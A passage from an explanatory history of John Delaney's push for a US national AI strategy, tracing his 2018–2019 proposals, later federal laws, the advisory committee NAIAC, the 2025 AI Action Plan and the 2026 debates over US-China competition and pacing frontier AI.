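Delaney returned to the subject on a Politico panel in July 2018. The Trump administration was still urging restraint. FedScoop's *What role should government play in setting a ‘vision’ for AI innovation?* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House technology official, as saying that the unknown was no excuse for the government to intervene in advance. Delaney thought it short-sighted to act as though AI had yet to arrive. Defense One's *U.S. Needs a National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, Lawmakers and Experts Say* reports him as saying that AI was already profoundly affecting people's lives.

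He wanted something like the American response to Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. The comparison fits research funding, which rose quickly in the years that followed, but it fits the rest of his strategy badly. The space programme was a government project with a visible goal, and Americans had just watched a rival get ahead of them. In 2018 American companies led much of the work on AI, and no single event, like a launch or landing, could show that the government had protected people's privacy or retrained enough drivers. The comparison also changed how his argument treated other countries, because it suggests an adversary to beat, whereas the op-ed had held up France as an example to learn from.

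Hurd, who was also on the panel, went further and said that at best America was tied with China, whose government could move quickly because it could force people to act. Walter Copan, who ran the government's standards institute and helped lead the White House AI committee, offered more than Kratsios had, saying that a strategy could set ethical standards and identify areas where AI should not be used. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complained that the committee had no place for civil society groups. Delaney's bill would have reserved seats for them.

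Delaney again joked about catastrophe, telling the audience that nobody would go to bed one night and wake up in the film *The Terminator*. He added that the kind of world people did wake up to would depend on their choices about investment, regulation and cooperation. But people could also lose control of AI gradually, through many such choices, and the joke doesn't rule that out.

### The presidential platform

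By then Delaney had been running for president for a year. On 25 July his campaign began airing a television ad in Iowa in which he promised that new technology could create more jobs than it displaced if the country prepared for it. The ad mentions neither AI nor a national strategy. In the campaign's accompanying press release, *Delaney Airs New TV Ad in Iowa on Automation* (2018), he called for large investments in research and for ethical and unbiased AI. The copy in Democracy in Action's *Focusing on the Future* (2018) ends with a reminder of the *Wired* op-ed.

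The strategy itself became part of his platform. Vote Smart's *Issue Position* (2019) gives the text under the date 1 January 2019. Its four points are work, national security, privacy and bias in programming, in that order, which is a different set from the four in the Brookings version. Competitiveness, previously one of the four, is now the purpose of the whole plan, which is to give the country what it needs to "win the international AI race".

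Delaney proposed more money for selected areas of research, incentives for technical experts to work for the government, an immigration system that valued such experts, and a crackdown on intellectual property theft. Adding immigration was an improvement, because the op-ed's proposals had not covered it.

He had also filled other gaps. An interagency process would coordinate the work, which partly answers the question of who would be in charge. The United States would lead other countries in agreeing rules of engagement, so that AI did not make governments readier to use force. This partly meets Miailhe's objection. A company would need a person's consent before using a phone to monitor their facial expressions. This is the kind of specific rule that Delaney had said a strategy should leave to Congress, and it's much more useful than a general commitment to privacy. Miller (2019) reported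 in *Ex-Rep. John Delaney, in presidential bid, links privacy legislation* that in April 2019 Delaney called on Congress or the states to pass privacy laws, particularly for the data that self-driving cars collect.

The platform's most striking number is less well supported. Delaney warned that without an effective strategy AI could displace 54 million workers by 2030, about a third of the American workforce. Hurd and Kelly cite a McKinsey estimate that up to a third of American workers might need to find new occupations, but that is an upper limit, and people who change occupations are not necessarily out of work for long. They also cite an Oxford study that estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk, and an OECD study that found a high risk of automation for about 14 percent of jobs across its member countries. Because these estimates differ so widely, the government had good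 reason to plan for several outcomes rather than rely on any one figure.

China took up more of his argument as the campaign went on. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With John Delaney*, he said that whoever controlled AI and similar technologies would in many ways control the economies of the future, and that America had to keep winning. His interviewer, the journalist Nicholas Kristof, pointed out that Chinese developers had huge databases and no privacy rules to hold them back. Delaney wanted stricter privacy rules in America but expected it to win anyway, because he thought the best innovators prefer to live in a liberal democracy.

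This is the best answer Delaney gave to Powles, because it accepts that protecting people may put America at a disadvantage in the competition. It also shows that the idea of a race fits awkwardly with the rest of his programme. If the winner really would control future economies, a president whose country was losing would face great pressure to relax the privacy rules. Delaney avoided this problem by assuming that America would not be losing.

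Delaney also kept citing foreign strategies loosely. According to the Council on Foreign Relations profile *John Delaney*, he called for an AI defence strategy and said the EU and China already had one. But the European Commission's April 2018 document was about industry, research, social change and law.

In late 2019 Golnar Pooya, an adviser to a venture capital firm, compared the Democratic candidates in *The great AI debate*, an opinion piece in The Hill. She found that most of them accepted the need for a national plan but that only Delaney had a full one, and she praised his cautious optimism. President Trump had by then launched the American AI Initiative, which she considered modest. The other Democratic candidates had mostly taken up single issues. Bernie Sanders, for example, wanted to ban police use of facial recognition, and Cory Booker had backed a bill on auditing algorithms.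 Delaney withdrew in January 2020, before any state had voted.

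## What the United States adopted, 2019 to 2026

On 11 February 2019, nine months after the op-ed, President Trump launched the American AI Initiative by signing *Executive Order 13859* (2019). The White House also published an article in *Wired* that day. Its summary of the article, *Why the U.S. Needs a Strategy for AI* (2019), opens with a 1964 government commission on automation and promises AI that "reflects American values". Delaney had asked for much the same in *Wired*, but neither the order nor the summary mentions him, and nothing shows that he influenced either. By then, Intel's chief executive, the Center for Data Innovation and others had also called for a strategy.

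The order did more for competitiveness than for the other three parts of Delaney's proposal (consumer protection, work and security). Trump told research-funding agencies to treat AI as a priority, open more of their data to outside researchers and give AI projects more time on government supercomputers. On security, he asked for an action plan, possibly secret, to protect America's advantage in AI against rival countries.

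On work, the order promoted apprenticeships, fellowships and computer science education. These help people who will build or use AI, but do little for a driver who loses a job to it. The order did the least on consumer protection, which Delaney had put first. It repeatedly mentions privacy and civil liberties, but mostly as things agencies should respect while they remove barriers to using AI. It gave people no new rights in their dealings with technology companies.

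The main criticism was about money. In *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding*, Cornillie (2019) reported that the initiative had no investment package and no long-term milestones. Amir Husain, who ran an AI company in Texas, asked him, "What exactly is the strategy?" Darrell West of Brookings expected the initiative to fall flat without new funding. In *White House AI Executive Order and DoD AI Strategy* (2019), a collection of comments from the defence think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre warned that taking money for AI from other sciences would harm the country in the long run.

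A president can't appropriate money, so the executive order couldn't provide any. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation made a fairer complaint, that the administration should ask Congress for large increases. The order at least required agencies to estimate each year how much they would spend on AI research. Such estimates were overdue, since according to Cornillie, the Pentagon had asked for about $1.9 billion for AI-related programmes in 2019, but his organisation could find only $592 million in unclassified AI contracts across the whole government the year before.

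Some experts still didn't think the country had a strategy. In National Journal's *As Congress pushes 'piecemeal' AI bills, two lawmakers press for cohesive strategy* (2020), Tim Hwang of Georgetown University said, "I'm still waiting on a strategy to emerge." Will Hurd and Robin Kelly, the House members who had held hearings on AI in 2018, had just published the first of four reports meant to provide a national AI strategy.

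### What survived of the FUTURE of AI Act

Two later laws contain wording very close to that of Delaney's bill. The first, the defence authorisation act for 2019, became law in August 2018, eight months after he introduced the bill. Dalton's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reprints its definition of AI. Like the bill's definition, it has five overlapping entries. Both texts refer to "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action", and both end with software agents and robots that achieve goals through the same seven activities, in the same order. The defence version leaves out the Turing test and has no separate entry for artificial general intelligence.

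Dalton traces the definition to the defence bill and doesn't mention Delaney's. But two groups of drafters are unlikely to have written the same lists independently, so one probably copied the other or both used the same source. Delaney's bill was in circulation by April 2018, when the Congressional Research Service (2018) found no official definition of AI and quoted the bill's instead. It later replaced the quotation with a reference to the defence act.

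Aspen Digital, which published Dalton's essay in a handbook, counts the definition among the four from which nearly all legal definitions of AI derive. Dalton thinks its breadth has caused trouble because it could cover basic statistical models and lets people label ordinary software as AI to win funding. In Dalton's view, the breadth is also a problem because lawmakers have reused the definition in regulation, where they need more precision.

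Congress enacted the second law, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, on 1 January 2021 as part of another defence act. It gave the initiative a legal basis, with a coordinating office, a strategic plan and measures of progress. It also required the Secretary of Commerce to set up an advisory committee, as Delaney's bill would have done.

The committee's duties, listed in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, again resemble the bill. They include advising on who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law, what AI could do for rural communities, and how it could improve "health care, cybersecurity, infrastructure, and disaster recovery", a list that appears word for word in the bill. This overlap is good evidence that the bill's text influenced the law, but weaker evidence that Delaney himself did, since he had left Congress two years earlier and Senator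 Cantwell, who sponsored the same text, was still there. It is not evidence that the op-ed had any influence.

The committee advises the President and the initiative's office, whereas Delaney's would have advised the Secretary. The committee's members must come from universities, companies, civil society and federal laboratories, but the law does not set a number of seats for each group. It also does not mention labour organisations, to which Delaney had given two seats. Unlike Delaney's proposal, the section has no clause on private donations, which is an improvement.

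The committee, known as NAIAC, was productive at first. It published two annual reports, the first with 14 objectives and 24 actions for the White House (NAIAC, 2024), and a subcommittee studied police use of AI. In January 2025, just after Trump returned to office, it approved ten priorities for his administration, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025).

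The committee has been quiet since then. The page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, which the government's standards institute, NIST, updated in July 2026, lists no upcoming meetings. NIST still accepts nominations but gives out members' names only on request. The administration has ended or suspended more than 100 other advisory committees, as NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026) reported, but Congress exempted NAIAC from the usual expiration rule. Congress did not specify how often NAIAC must meet, whereas Delaney's bill would have required two in-person meetings a year and a remote one every two months.

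### Delaney's later work on AI

Delaney went back to business after his presidential campaign and founded a bank that finances clean energy. In 2022 he became co-chair of an AI commission set up by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. The commission heard from more than 87 experts and published its report, *Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation*, in March 2023.

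The commission concluded that failing to regulate AI would harm the economy and might weaken individual rights, a notable conclusion for a business lobby to publish. But the commissioners wanted new laws only where existing ones left gaps, and preferred voluntary standards that companies helped to write. The Hill's *US Chamber commission says AI regulation should be 'top priority' for Congress* (2023) called the report short on specifics. Besides its two chairs, the commission had ten members. Five worked for companies, including IBM and Salesforce, and five for universities and think tanks. None came from a union or a civil rights group, although Delaney's bill had reserved seats for both.

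Delaney had once wanted a kind of bill of rights for people who deal with technology companies. In October 2022 the White House published a nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the Blueprint would make America less competitive and that its definitions were too broad. It repeated the complaint in *U.S. Chamber's AI Commission Report Highlights the Promise of AI* (2023), the press release for Delaney's report. Delaney's statement in the release doesn't mention the Blueprint. He warned of "potential large scale job disruptions" and called for close cooperation between government and industry.

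He was blunter in Christoff's early 2023 podcast interview, *Facts Favor the Optimist*. He said that technology executives kept their own children away from their products, so it was immoral not to regulate those products for other people's children. He thought Congress could agree on children's privacy and on updating antitrust law, because the largest technology companies could stop new ones from establishing themselves. He also said that too much regulation definitely stifles innovation, a concession he had not made at Brookings in 2018.

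### The Action Plan and the federal measures of 2026

The United States now has a document that its government calls a national strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the second Trump administration published in July 2025. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), written for a hearing that January, treats it as the President's AI strategy. The hearing's only witness was Michael Kratsios, who now runs the White House science office and had told the 2018 White House summit that the government should often get out of the way.

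Much of the plan follows that advice. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarises the administration's aims as removing regulatory barriers, speeding up the construction of AI infrastructure, discouraging state regulation and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. These aims take up the competitiveness part of Delaney's call, but they put more weight on spreading American products than on the basic research he emphasised.

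The United States has also done much on security. The 2019 defence act created a National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that the country was not ready to compete with China and asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. By March 2026, the aims of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation included keeping American AI safe from adversaries and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026).

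The Action Plan goes further than the 2019 order on employment. It directs the Department of Labor to study how AI affects jobs and to fund rapid retraining for people who lose theirs, but only from its existing budget. Delaney had asked for both the study and the retraining.

Consumer protection has made the least progress. The February edition of Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists only one AI law as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. Online political advertising was one of Delaney's first examples in 2018, but a bill against deceptive AI-made material about candidates had not moved past introduction by August 2026, according to a later edition of the tracker.

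The administration has also tried to stop states from filling the gap with their own AI laws. In March 2026, April McClain Delaney, who is married to John Delaney and holds his old House seat, co-led a bill to repeal an executive order on state AI laws. *Rep. McClain Delaney Joins Colleagues in Introducing Legislation* (2026), from her office, describes the order as an attempt to impose a moratorium on such laws.

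Policy on the most advanced models has been much less settled. That spring some officials wanted to regulate AI like a drug, only a couple of months after the White House had proposed a light-touch national framework, the Washington Examiner complained in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, wrote in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026) that the administration had suggested banning the release of unsafe models and then backtracked, and that the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's model from its computers while the National Security Agency was installing it.

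In June, Trump signed a delayed order asking companies to let the government examine their top models up to 30 days before release, which the order described as voluntary. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. One of the better arguments for a national strategy was that it would coordinate the agencies, but there was little coordination in 2026 even though the United States had a strategy.

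### Whether the United States fell behind

The op-ed's warning that the United States could fall behind has not come true, at least for the technology itself. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models are some months behind, although they lead among models that anyone can download and run. No European company is among the leaders, including in France, which Delaney held up as an example.

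The gap in investment is larger. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Transformer that American companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, while Chinese developers concentrated on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion in total. These are selected examples, not national totals. Chinese companies also have fewer advanced chips, which limits their computing power.

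American companies already led in AI in 2018, as Delaney acknowledged to Bloomberg Law, and the government adopted its strategies afterwards. The strategies therefore didn't create the lead, but it might have shrunk without them. Nobody knows what would have happened if Washington had done nothing, so the lead doesn't show whether Delaney was wrong to want a strategy.

The Biden administration began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, which must account for some of the chip shortage there. But the op-ed had not proposed export controls, and in 2019 Castro had specifically asked the White House to resist them. The private investment is harder to credit to the government, since the 2019 order provided no new funds and the Action Plan came out when the investment boom was well under way.

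The United States could also have the best AI models in the world without meeting Delaney's other goals, such as retraining workers and protecting their privacy.

His warning about concentration has held up better. He feared that a few companies would control the most basic science of the future, and three now make the strongest models. In 2018, one of them, OpenAI, was a small non-profit laboratory, and another, Anthropic, did not exist. Newcomers could therefore still reach the top, but they needed enormous funding, some of it from established companies such as Microsoft. The 2020 Act created a twelve-seat task force, with four seats for universities, to plan a national resource for AI research. This was the kind of public investment Delaney had in mind, but it was far smaller than what the companies were spending.

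### The debate over pacing AI

By September 2026 the argument in Washington was about whether AI was advancing too quickly. Doescher (2026) recounts in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* that the heads of the leading laboratories had asked the government to regulate the industry and slow development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, detailed his proposal in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposed a general pause but wanted outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

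Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went further with a bill to pause advanced AI development temporarily, which he discussed with Fadel (2026) in *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development*. Bullis (2026) counted dozens of other AI bills in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Trump largely dismissed the concerns about AI as fearmongering, according to Hallas (2026) in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, and Doescher agreed with him that weak AI was the greater danger. Democrats will make AI regulation a priority when the new Congress meets in January, but McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected the administration to oppose it strongly.

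Members of Congress now talk openly about the kind of catastrophe Delaney dismissed in 2018. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable in April where the discussion turned to existential fears.

Opponents of slowing down usually argue that China would not do the same. Transformer argues that companies have promoted the idea of a race because it serves them. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned at a Senate hearing in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Delaney, who cited that hearing as proof of lawmakers' ignorance, later proposed a restriction of that kind, on phones that monitor people's expressions. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on safety testing also used the argument about China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Action Plan.

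Transformer also questions whether China is in the race that Americans describe. China's main AI blueprint is about using AI throughout the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence. (Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, which has itself called for tighter export controls on China.)

Companies can have selfish reasons for saying something true, and Transformer accepts that some of the people who warn about China are sincere. Liccardo thinks the competition is real, though he does not admire the administration's policy. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026), he wrote that no amount of regulation would stop AI development and that slowing down would let China write the rules for the next century. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* also accepts that the United States is competing with China, but its subtitle adds that America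 needs more than innovation to compete.

Transformer's evidence counts against the idea of a race to build general AI first. It is much weaker evidence against the economic competition Delaney described in his op-ed, because a country that spreads AI through its factories is competing whether or not it wants superintelligence. But even if the competition is real, it doesn't determine what a government should do. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Liccardo's argument also depends on China refusing to slow down if America did, and the two governments may be testing that assumption. In September Fortune reported that they were quietly discussing limits on AI, even as Trump publicly rejected such limits.
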